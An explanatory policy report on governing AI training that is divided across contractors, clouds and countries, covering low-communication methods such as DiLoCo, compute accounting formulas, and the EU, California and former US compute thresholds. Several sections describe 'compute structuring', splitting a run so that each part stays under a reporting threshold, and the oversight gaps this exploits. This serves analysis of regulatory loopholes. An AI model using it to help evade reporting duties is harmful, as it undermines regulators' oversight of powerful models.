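# Governing AI training that is split across contractors, clouds and countries

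## How training is divided and why the law can miss the whole

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust during training until the model does what its developer wants. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The main stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers often rent the chips and hire other firms for part of the labour, so making one model can involve several companies and countries. Governments have begun to regulate this work, but their rules apply to an amount of computing, a kind of company or a place. When a project is split among several companies, countries and computing runs, every participant can be within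 the law while no authority is responsible for the model as a whole.

### What goes into a model

Developers and data workers start by collecting enormous quantities of text, images and other material, removing duplicates and harmful content, and labeling some of the data by hand. The developer then pretrains the model on billions or trillions of examples. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and it produces a base model, which holds a great deal of general information but has no particular use yet.

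Post-training adapts the base model to a particular use. A developer may train the model further on a narrower set of examples (fine-tuning), such as a large collection of radiological images, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Sometimes people judge which outputs are good; for mathematics and computer code, the developer can reward answers that can be verified as correct. The *International AI Safety Report* rates post-training as moderately computing-intensive and highly labour-intensive, although artificially generated data has begun to replace some of the human work. The developer tests the model between rounds and continues training until the results meet its specification, so testing is part of making a model as well as a way of inspecting it afterwards.

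These stages overlap, and different developers sometimes carry them out. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft's account of its new data centres, describes training as a set of jobs with separate technical needs, rather than the single job it used to be. Developers can also use distillation, in which they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model that may belong to someone else.

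All of this uses computing power, or "compute". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, explains that the word can mean either the hardware or the amount of calculation a task takes. Laws on training mostly use the amount, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Pistillo and colleagues liken the amount to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, in operations per second, would then be the car's speed.

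A chip that performs one quadrillion (10^15) operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Running without interruption, 10,000 such chips would finish in about 116 days. The FLOP total would be the same if half of the chips were in another country or belonged to another company, so it doesn't show who did the work or where.

Chips in these numbers are expensive to buy and house. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the large upfront cost and economies of scale as the reasons developers so often rent from a compute provider, a company that sells the use of its machines. According to the paper, a provider could probably recognise a large training run and measure its compute from billing records and basic technical data. Without access to the customer's code and data, it could not check what the customer trained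 on or which tests the customer ran.

One developer can have many suppliers. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Google, Amazon and Nvidia chips, with Amazon as its main training partner, according to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* adds SpaceX to the list of companies that rent it computing power. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's compute bill for half a year was $8.9 billion, less than a third of which went on serving customers.

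### Division across sites, companies and countries

Microsoft can split a single training job between its sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta over a dedicated fibre network. Each chip works on a slice of the data and must share its results with all the others before the model updates, so one slow connection leaves the other chips waiting. That is why developers used to keep a training run inside one building. Microsoft says it built the second site so far from the first because of land and power.

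Microsoft has a product to sell here, but outside researchers give the same motive. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the power demand of the largest runs at well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. A single location can rarely supply that much easily. They name OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models already trained across several data centres, though neither company has published how far apart the sites were. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) adds cooling and floor space to the constraints. Observer's *The Fight Over Data Centers* (2026) counts at least 75 US projects, worth roughly $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026.

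Kryś and colleagues call training across separate sites "distributed" when one developer coordinates the sites, and "decentralised" when many independent participants contribute the machines and nobody has central control. Both have become easier because newer methods need far less communication between machines.

Training that is split across companies is often split across sites too. Microsoft owns the Wisconsin and Atlanta data centres, which support the work of OpenAI and other developers. Chip shortages also divide the work, since a developer that cannot get enough chips from one supplier turns to others. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* describes it as standard practice to lease from large cloud companies, data centre operators and newer firms that specialise in renting out chips. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company chooses among them on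 performance, reliability, timing and cost. Developers also use outside firms for specialist skills. A developer that wants a model to interpret radiological images needs people who can tell whether it has interpreted them correctly, and it may be simpler to hire a firm of such people than to employ them.

Work crosses borders for much the same reasons, but unevenly. Data labelling takes a lot of human labour, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that changes in wages or in the rules on cross-border contracting affect it directly. Computing is more mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both looked for small sites in the Nordic countries, and Anthropic in the UK as well, but mainly to run finished models, which is much easier to spread across sites than training. Anthropic also said that the "vast majority" of the capacity in its 2026 deal with Google and Broadcom would be in the United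 States. Kryś and colleagues and Observer describe single pretraining runs that span continents, but these come from start-ups and open networks, not the leading developers.

Some divisions do have to do with the law. Heim and colleagues warn that strict supervision in one country could send AI work to countries with weaker supervision. A developer could also split a run to keep each part under a legal limit. Kryś and colleagues think this has become significantly more feasible, but are uncertain how likely anyone is to attempt it. A regulator can't tell from a contract with a second cloud company whether the customer needed more chips or wanted privacy.

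### What a law can attach to

A legal trigger is a fact that makes a duty apply. For AI training, there are three kinds: the amount of computing used, a party's role, and a place or nationality.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first working example of a compute threshold, which it set at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on entering office. California's legislature passed a bill with the same threshold in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, has a compute threshold in Article 51(2). *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of such thresholds, finds that all of them count training compute and that none imposes a duty on inference, the running of a finished model.

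Pistillo and colleagues explain why compute thresholds are attractive. More training compute generally goes with a more capable model, and a developer can estimate the figure before training starts and an authority can verify it afterwards. A high threshold also doesn't affect universities and small companies, because a run on that scale costs millions of dollars. But they acknowledge that compute is an imprecise measure of danger, and would use a threshold as a filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

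Role-based triggers put a duty on the developer of a model, the compute provider or the exporter of the chips. Executive Order 14110 used the first two. Developers had to report on models above the threshold, and the order called for cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a highly capable model. Such duties work only if someone fits the role. Heim and colleagues note that an AI company that owns its data centres could argue that it is not anyone's customer, so they would extend the provider's duties to companies that supply their own computing.

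The third kind of trigger depends on where the chips are, where a company has its headquarters or who ultimately owns it. A US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips combines all three kinds of trigger (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

### How lawful parts can defeat a rule

These rules are meant to govern the model, or whoever ends up with the computing power, but their conditions usually apply to only one part of the work, such as one company's usage, one shipment or one data centre. If the parts are small enough, or sit with the right companies in the right countries, each can meet its condition while the activity the rule was meant to catch goes ahead.

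Bank regulators encountered this problem long ago. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that federal bank examiners use, explains that a bank adds up a person's cash deposits over one business day, across all its domestic branches, if it knows the deposits belong together. A customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and another $9,900 on Tuesday therefore does not trigger a report.

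FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a ruling by the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, accepts that the two deposits do not count together for the report. But if the customer split the money to avoid the report, the splitting is itself unlawful and is called structuring. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, which Congress added in 1986, applies to anyone who structures a transaction, or helps to, "for the purpose of evading" the reporting duty. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. Banks must have systems to look for the pattern and report suspected cases of $5,000 or more.

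Compute structuring applies the same manoeuvre to a training run, dividing it so that each part stays below a legal threshold that the whole would cross. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explicitly makes the comparison with money laundering rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how a developer could split a run into many smaller tasks, each within the limit for a single cluster of chips, and warns that this would be hard to detect unless somebody links and audits usage across clusters and over time. Nobody is currently responsible for doing this. Kryś and colleagues suggest that a provider might notice signs of a split run in its customer's network traffic, but they expect detection to be difficult unless providers share information.

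The comparison with banking is useful but imperfect. One customer's deposits always add up to a larger sum, but two blocks of computing add up to a larger training run only if both went into the same model. A provider that sees only one block may have no way of knowing whether they did. Banks also report to a single national government, whereas cloud companies in different countries may have no authority in common.

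The harder problem is that structuring is an offence only when the purpose is evasion, so the law rightly leaves alone a shopkeeper who happens to bank $9,900 every evening. A threshold for AI training, however, exists because the model might be dangerous, and the model is equally capable whether its developer split the work to avoid a report or because the first data centre ran out of power. A ban on deliberate structuring would not cover the second developer.

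Triggers based on location can fail in the same way. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that for some years US rules kept companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced AI chips but appeared to let them rent time on those chips in other countries. Chip imports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose sharply. BIS, the US agency that runs export controls, now says its rules have forbidden such rentals since 2023, which probably surprised companies that thought each step was legal.

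### An invented example

A firm in country A commissions an AI model from a contractor in country B. The contractor trains the model on rented computers, using 7×10^25 FLOP at a cloud in country C and 5×10^25 FLOP at a cloud in country D. The total is 1.2×10^26 FLOP, which is above 10^26 even though each cloud's share is below it.

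## Training one model in several places

The contractor in that example can train one model on both clouds only if the chips in country C and the chips in country D keep their weights synchronized. Newer methods make this practical over long distances by reducing the traffic between sites, often by a factor of up to 500, according to Kryś and colleagues. Some people now doubt that a legal limit on training compute can remain effective when developers can use these methods.

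### Why the chips had to be together

Dividing the training data among the chips, as Microsoft does, is called data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, runs a small batch of its data through that copy and calculates a gradient: a list of numbers, one per weight, giving the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's errors on that batch. The groups then exchange their gradients, take the average and apply it to every copy. One step looks like this:

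new weights = old weights − rate × average gradient

The rate is a small number that controls how far the weights move. After the step, all the copies are identical again and the next step begins. A large run has tens or hundreds of thousands of steps.

In an example from Kryś and colleagues, processing a batch takes four seconds and the exchange takes one, so the chips are idle a fifth of the time. If the exchange goes over the public internet and takes 60 seconds, the chips do useful work only 6.25% of the time (4 seconds in every 64). Exchanging once every 500 batches raises that to over 97%.

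Another reason to keep the chips within a group close together is that a large model doesn't fit on one chip. The group divides the model among its chips, which exchange intermediate results many times within a single step. Most low-communication methods reduce communication only between groups, so each group is still a conventional cluster with very fast internal links.

### Exchanging updates less often

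The simplest remedy is to let each site train by itself for many steps and then average the sites' weights. This is called local SGD, where SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure described above. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) notes that the idea is decades old. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and simple versions of the method produce a noticeably worse model.

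DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a Google DeepMind method from 2023 that keeps the long stretches of separate training and changes how the sites combine their results. One round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts from the same weights, w.
2. Site i trains on its own data for H steps and finishes with weights wᵢ.
3. The site works out how far it has moved: dᵢ = w − wᵢ.
4. The sites average these changes: D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dM) / M, where M is the number of sites.
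5. A second, "outer" optimiser treats D as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared weights, from which every site starts the next round.

If the outer optimiser just subtracts D, the result is the plain average of the sites' weights, and the method is local SGD again. Take a single weight that starts at 10 and ends up at 9.0 at one site and 9.4 at the other. The changes are 1.0 and 0.6, their average is 0.8, and the new weight is 9.2. DiLoCo adds momentum, a running total v of the changes in earlier rounds:

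new v = m × old v + D

new w = old w − r × (D + m × new v)

Here m is a number between 0 and 1 that makes older changes fade, and r is the outer rate. If earlier rounds also moved the weight down, it now moves further down than it would have without them. This greatly improves the finished model compared with plain averaging.

DiLoCo reduces how much data the sites send in total, but they still send it all at once. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different steps, so the traffic is steady. The sites keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the combined result a few steps later.

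Both methods still require every site to keep pace with the others. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) calls DiLoCo's exchanges brittle when a machine is slow or fails, and at large scale some machine is nearly always failing. Decoupled DiLoCo (2026) removes this requirement. A separate program, the syncer, holds the master copy of the weights on ordinary processors. Once a minimum number of sites have reported, it collects a fragment from those that are ready, allowing the others a short grace period if there is time to spare. It then applies the outer update and sends the fragment back. A site that breaks down can copy the current state from a healthy one when it returns.

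Some sites will have done more work than others since the last exchange, so the syncer gives each contribution a weight:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken)

A token is a word or a piece of one. The syncer needs the token counts to combine the updates properly, and they are also a running record of how much of the training each site has done.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a training run on 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. Conventional training that could continue on fewer chips after a failure and add chips back later did useful work 58% of the time. Dividing the same chips into eight independent groups raised this to 88%. The team also trained a small model with a temporary increase from four groups to sixteen during the run, which used the same total compute but finished in 62% of the time.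 The sites training a model can therefore change during a run.

### What the connection has to carry

Suppose two campuses train a model with 100 billion parameters (the weights), each stored in 2 bytes. A full exchange is then 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits, in each direction. If a step takes 10 seconds and the campuses exchange updates at every step, the link must carry 160 gigabits a second each way. If they exchange updates every 100 steps, they have 1,000 seconds to send the same amount, and 1.6 gigabits a second is enough.

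Both figures assume that the data travels while the chips are computing. If the chips had to wait for the data, a 1.6 Gbit/s link would take 1,000 seconds to deliver the 200 gigabytes. That is as long as the chips train between exchanges, so they would be idle half the time. Streaming avoids the wait by sending the model in fragments during training. With 100 equal fragments, each step needs only 2 gigabytes of traffic, which the same link can just about deliver in 10 seconds. Connecting eight campuses in a ring, instead of two, raises the required bandwidth by a factor of 1.75.

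The sites can also compress what they send. Douillard, Rush and colleagues cut each number from 16 bits to 4 with almost no loss, which would bring the example down to 0.4 Gbit/s. Cutting to 2 bits did serious damage in their tests. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective method. Each participant sends only the 64 largest numbers from every block of 4,096, roughly rounded, and saves the remainder to add to its next update. This would shrink the 200 gigabytes to less than 3.

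The difference matters most for home connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts a typical consumer's upload speed at around 60 megabits a second. At that speed, sending 200 gigabytes would take more than seven hours, while sending the compressed version would take about six minutes.

The largest laboratories can also buy more bandwidth, so DiLoCo is one of several options for them. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel said that Microsoft alone had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. Kryś and colleagues mention the large amount of unused fibre already in the ground in the United States.

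*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement, reports using the company's method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. The technical paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a large conventional run between distant sites would reserve enough bandwidth beforehand. The more useful result is that the distributed run was about as fast as the same method inside one data centre.

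### The cost in quality

Splitting training across several places reduces performance very little at the sizes researchers have tested. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model conventionally and with Decoupled DiLoCo, using eight groups. The conventional model averaged 67.8 on text tests and 56.2 on image tests, and the Decoupled DiLoCo model averaged 68.0 and 55.3. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, sixteen groups did slightly worse than eight. Results after post-training were mixed. A 5-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored higher than its conventional counterpart on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8) and lower on general knowledge (18.6 against 21.4).

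The inventors ran these experiments themselves. The paper acknowledges that another team's variant of DiLoCo did worse than conventional training, and that post-training did not fix the difference. The leading developers' models are also much larger than 9 billion parameters. Kryś and colleagues cite a study in which DiLoCo's results improved relative to conventional training as models grew, and Google's team has seen the same trend. If the trend continues, quality won't be much of an obstacle, but nobody has published a comparison at close to the scale of a leading model.

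### Runs over the internet

The large laboratories have trained models across multiple sites since at least Google DeepMind's first Gemini model, according to Transformer. Training runs over the ordinary internet are much smaller, but their organisers publish far more about them.

INTELLECT-1, a 2024 project by the start-up Prime Intellect, used a form of DiLoCo. Each machine trained for about 38 minutes at a time, and the group then spent an average of 8.3 minutes exchanging updates, so the chips were training 82.1% of the time. Participants in Covenant-72B, a later model about seven times the size, trained for 20 minutes at a time and exchanged updates in 70 seconds, so their chips were training 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues, who ran the project, described it in March 2026 as the largest collaborative run of its kind.

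Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join Covenant-72B without asking permission, so the project needed protection against useless or dishonest contributions. A validator program tested whether each participant's update improved the model on small samples of data. It also checked whether the update helped more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data, since an update copied from someone else would show no such difference. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator accepted 16.9.

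*Agora* (2026) reports a run from July that used less computing power but was open to people with much weaker machines. Over 40 days, 330 contributing machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model called Pluralis-8B. The system places different layers of the model on different machines, so each card holds only part of it. This normally requires a lot of communication, and the developers had to cut the traffic between layers a hundredfold to make it practical.

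The compute figures below are estimates, using the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | By approval; up to 14 machines with 112 H100 chips |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | By approval |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | Open; at least 70 in total, no more than 20 counted per round |
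| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6×10^22 | Open; 330 machines |

Even Covenant-72B used only about a two-hundredth of the 10^26 operations at which President Biden's order would have required a report. These models have improved a lot, however. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and Consilience scored 24.2%, which is about what guessing would get. Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly better than the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the conventional way on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 did better on several other tests, and it dates from 2023, so matching it is a long way from matching the best current models.

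### Who controls a divided run

GPT-4.5 and Covenant-72B were both trained on machines in different places, but a government with questions about GPT-4.5 would know to contact OpenAI. Kryś and colleagues therefore want policymakers to treat distributed training, like OpenAI's, separately from decentralised projects like Covenant-72B. They expect distributed training will mainly help the leading companies get around limits on electricity and stay ahead.

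Their worries are mostly about decentralised training. Machines in many hands are harder to find than a large data centre. More groups could also pool enough chips to make capable models, which would matter more if the companies that now release their models openly stopped doing so. There may also be nobody a government could order to stop. When a developer publishes a model's weights, people still need expensive clusters to run it at scale, and a government can intervene there. A network whose participants coordinate directly with one another would have no such obvious point of intervention. Splitting a run to stay under a legal limit is possible with either kind of multi-site training.

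They also see advantages in decentralised training. It could use the large amount of data that people and companies would never give to an AI developer, without moving it or sending it across a border. Collectively owned models could also be a counterweight to a few very powerful companies.

How much control is lost depends on how decentralised these runs are. Kryś and colleagues reported in 2025 that no training system was fully decentralised, although some developers were aiming for that. Anyone could join the Covenant-72B run, but a team chose the model and data and lowered the outer learning rate when progress stalled. Participants exchanged updates through one company's storage service, and a validator determined whose work counted. A regulator could have found someone to contact, but it might have had more difficulty identifying the 70 or more participants, whom the project tracked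 only by their registrations on a blockchain, a shared public ledger.

### Why post-training is easier to spread

In pretraining, every pass of data through the model is followed by a calculation of how to change the weights. In reinforcement learning, the model first produces many attempts at a problem, each of which may be thousands of tokens long, and a scoring system rates them before the developer updates the weights. Kryś and colleagues say there can easily be 1,000 passes through the model for each calculation of how to change the weights.

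Most of this work requires only a machine that can run the model, which takes much less memory than training it. The machine sends back text and scores, which are tiny compared with a gradient, and needs a fresh copy of the weights from time to time. For example, an Apple M3 Ultra computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, but could not feasibly pretrain a model of that size.

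A developer could therefore pretrain in one large cluster and spread much of the later work over small data centres or even home computers, though it would still need a cluster to update the weights. There is little evidence so far that this produces good models. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, which went through reinforcement learning on scattered machines, seems to have done worse on independent tests than the model it started from. Kryś and colleagues aren't sure whether this was caused by the scattering or by more general problems with reinforcement learning.

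### What becomes of compute thresholds

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that a legal threshold based on compute will not last. His essay, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, appeared after California's governor vetoed the state's AI bill in 2024, and only part of it concerns training in several places. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more companies. If the government raises it, developers learn to get the same results with less computing, and their models fall below it. Ball's example is GPT-4, which much smaller models matched on important tests within 18 months. He adds that a run spread over many data centres may not look large at any one of them, so a customer check triggered by a certain amount of use per facility could miss it.

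Ball said he didn't know whether training could work across data centres with different owners or different types of chip, or how many sites it could span. Since then, Covenant-72B has been trained on machines from dozens of owners, and Google has trained a small model on two generations of its own chips at once with no loss of quality. His technical guess has held up well, at least for models of modest size.

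The legal conclusion doesn't follow as easily. DiLoCo reduces the traffic between chips, but the chips still have to do roughly the same number of calculations. Kryś and colleagues similarly expect export controls to remain relevant because the leading developers will still need enormous numbers of chips. But splitting training across providers makes it harder for any one of them to see the total amount of computation.

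The biggest runs will probably also remain easy to see. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a report from October 2025, sketches a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres (it says "decentralized" for what Kryś and colleagues call distributed). Each site would use more than 800 megawatts on average, enough for over 600,000 households by Kryś and colleagues' figures. So even a deliberately spread-out run would need a dozen industrial sites, each with a power supply that the local utility and most of the neighbours would know about. Epoch AI doubts that developers will do this soon, and expects them to build single sites of several gigawatts first. Its *Power demands of frontier AI training* finds that companies are planning several such sites by 2030, although training across campuses is becoming more practical.

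Volunteers are unlikely to catch up with runs of that size. Epoch AI calculates that decentralised training over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year and could technically work at the scale of the leading models, but thinks its developers are unlikely to gather that much computing this decade. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak and passed 10^18 operations a second. At exactly that speed, 10^26 operations would take just over three years, even assuming, far too generously, that the machines would be as good at training AI as at simulating proteins.

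But a threshold of 10^26 is below the frontier and falls further behind it every year. If decentralised runs kept growing twentyfold each year from Covenant-72B's level, they would reach the threshold in less than two years. The July run was smaller, so this may well not happen. An ordinary company could reach it sooner. The 10,000 chips that could complete such a run in about 116 days could be split into ten clusters of 1,000, and if the connections between them worked well, the run would take only a little longer. None of those clusters would need a power station. A government that looked only for giant data centres would find the leading developers but could easily miss this company. The company would have the figures to calculate the run's total compute, because it has to combine the work of all ten clusters.

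## Counting the computing in a divided run

There are two common ways to calculate that total, one from the model and one from the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both and let developers use either. The guidelines explain how the Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets the AI Act, and it will base its enforcement on them. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

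### Two formulas

For a large language model of the simplest kind, the estimate from the model is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Running a token through the model takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to change the weights takes about four more. In "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token, P is the total number of parameters. Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for those P is the number used per token.

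Suppose the contractor in the invented example trains a dense model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the cloud in country C processes 11.7 trillion of the tokens and the cloud in country D processes 8.3 trillion, their shares are about 7 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The estimate from the hardware is:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they run, H is their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the fraction of the peak speed they achieve. Say the cloud in country D supplies 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and they run at 40% utilisation for 72 days. The result is again about 5×10^25 FLOP. The cloud in country C would need 28,000 of these chips to do its share in the same time.

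If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. It can do the same for each cloud. The European Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, if the developer documents its assumptions. An error of that size could put an estimate on the wrong side of a threshold. For example, a run that used 1.2×10^26 operations could be estimated at 8.4×10^25, which is below California's threshold of 10^26.

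### Who has the figures

The contractor knows how big its model is and how much text it has used, but neither cloud provider normally does. Each provider does know how many chips it supplied, of what type and for how long, because providers already bill customers by the chip-hour, as Pistillo and colleagues note.

Utilisation is harder for a cloud to know. At 100% utilisation, the chips in country D would have performed 1.25×10^26 operations in 72 days, more than the contractor's entire run. At 30% they would have performed less than 4×10^25. The cloud couldn't tell from its bills alone whether the customer had crossed 10^26 operations on the cloud's machines, let alone what the customer was doing in country C. The chips' peak speed is uncertain too, because most AI chips work faster with less precise numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so anyone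 using the hardware formula has to know which precision the customer used. Technical measurements could narrow the range, but a provider would have to collect them.

A cloud provider's bill also includes work that doesn't count towards the legal total. The developer may have tested the model, run an experiment it later abandoned or trained something else. The provider's figures are therefore better for checking a developer's declaration than for replacing it. If the developer declares far less computing than it paid for, a regulator can ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

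Reinforcement learning complicates the accounting. Between updates, the model generates many attempts at problems, and each token it generates takes only about 2 × P operations, so the 6 × P × D formula doesn't fit this work. If the contractor's model generated 5 trillion tokens this way, that would add 10^25 FLOP, as much as the EU's threshold. A contractor that spread this work over dozens of small data centres would have to collect token counts from all of them.

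### What the EU adds up

Under the EU guidelines, a model is probably "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. If a general-purpose model's training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider, the company responsible for it under the Act, must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

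The EU's 10^25 threshold applies to cumulative compute, which in principle means all the computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. Pistillo and colleagues point out that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run. A figure from a company's technical report may therefore be lower than the total that counts toward the threshold.

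The Commission starts counting at the beginning of the main pretraining run. Any later work on the model by the provider, or by others on its behalf, is treated as part of the same model, even after release. A company can't restart the count by hiring a contractor for the fine-tuning, no matter whose chips the contractor uses or where they are.

Generating training data can also add to the total. If a developer uses a model to write 100 training examples and keeps the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts. But publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. One company could therefore use a lot of computing to make a dataset and publish it, and another could train on it without counting that computing.

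Other exclusions are:

- evaluations and other tests that don't improve the model;
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs in reinforcement learning;
- repeated calculations that a developer does only to save memory.

The developer must estimate the total before the main run begins. If it expects to exceed 10^25, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. If not, it should keep track of its computing throughout the model's life, in case later training takes the model over the threshold. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the computing total suggests, but it must provide evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold.

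The threshold hasn't changed since 2024, although the Commission can change it. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that the Commission had not committed to making one, and that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. In July the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists the main changes, which don't include the compute threshold. The law firm also mentions guidelines on general-purpose models, giving two different 2026 dates for them, but these are probably the 2025 guidelines because the 10^23 criterion it describes dates from that year. The Commission has been able to impose fines under these rules since 2 August 2026.

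### California's threshold and the revoked US order

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Orrick doesn't mention computing used to generate synthetic data, which the EU expressly includes.

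SB 53 also has a company-size test. It defines a "large frontier developer" as one with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that meet both tests (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 applied its threshold of 10^26 operations to both developers and cloud providers. Harned notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that cloud providers had to report a foreign customer only if the customer also used a cluster in a single data centre, with connections of 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. Developers and owners of clusters that large had a separate duty to report them.

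A cluster of that speed would need 100,000 of the chips in the example. Two buildings with 60,000 chips each would not have qualified, even if they trained one model together. The condition also excluded smaller clusters that ran for longer. Moving the contractor's whole run into one building would not have changed the cloud's duty, because 48,000 chips have a maximum speed of only 4.8×10^19, even though they would have performed more than 10^26 operations by the end of the run.

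SB 1047 defined a cluster using the same computing speed and network figures as the executive order, but didn't require the machines to be in one data centre. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Here is how the invented example compares with each threshold, leaving aside whether the law would reach a contractor in country B:

| Rule | Country C: 7×10^25 | Country D: 5×10^25 | Total: 1.2×10^26 |
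|---|---|---|---|
| EU: 10^25 | Above | Above | Above |
| California: 10^26 | Below | Below | Above |
| US order, developer's report: 10^26 | Below | Below | Above |
| US order, cloud's report: 10^26 in one large data centre | Below | Below | Not added together |

The EU's threshold is so low that either share of the run would cross it, which makes the rule hard to avoid by using a second cloud. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, whether the run crossed it would depend on someone adding the two shares together, as it does in California. Both laws require the addition, but a regulator with records from only one of the clouds would see only a share below 10^26.

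### Building on someone else's model

Developers often start from a model whose weights another company has released. If all of them were responsible for the whole model, a student who fine-tuned one for an afternoon could have the same duties as the company that spent months training it. But if none of them were, a company could do a large part of the training and leave the original developer responsible for the result.

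The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. As a rough test, it asks whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. This fallback can be much stricter. If the original took 6×10^25 FLOP, a company that knows this can use up to 2×10^25 FLOP before it becomes a provider, six times as much as a company that doesn't.

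The Commission uses a fraction because training on the same amount of extra data takes more computing with a larger model. SB 1047 instead set a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations for fine-tuning, and Pistillo and colleagues report that the fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million.

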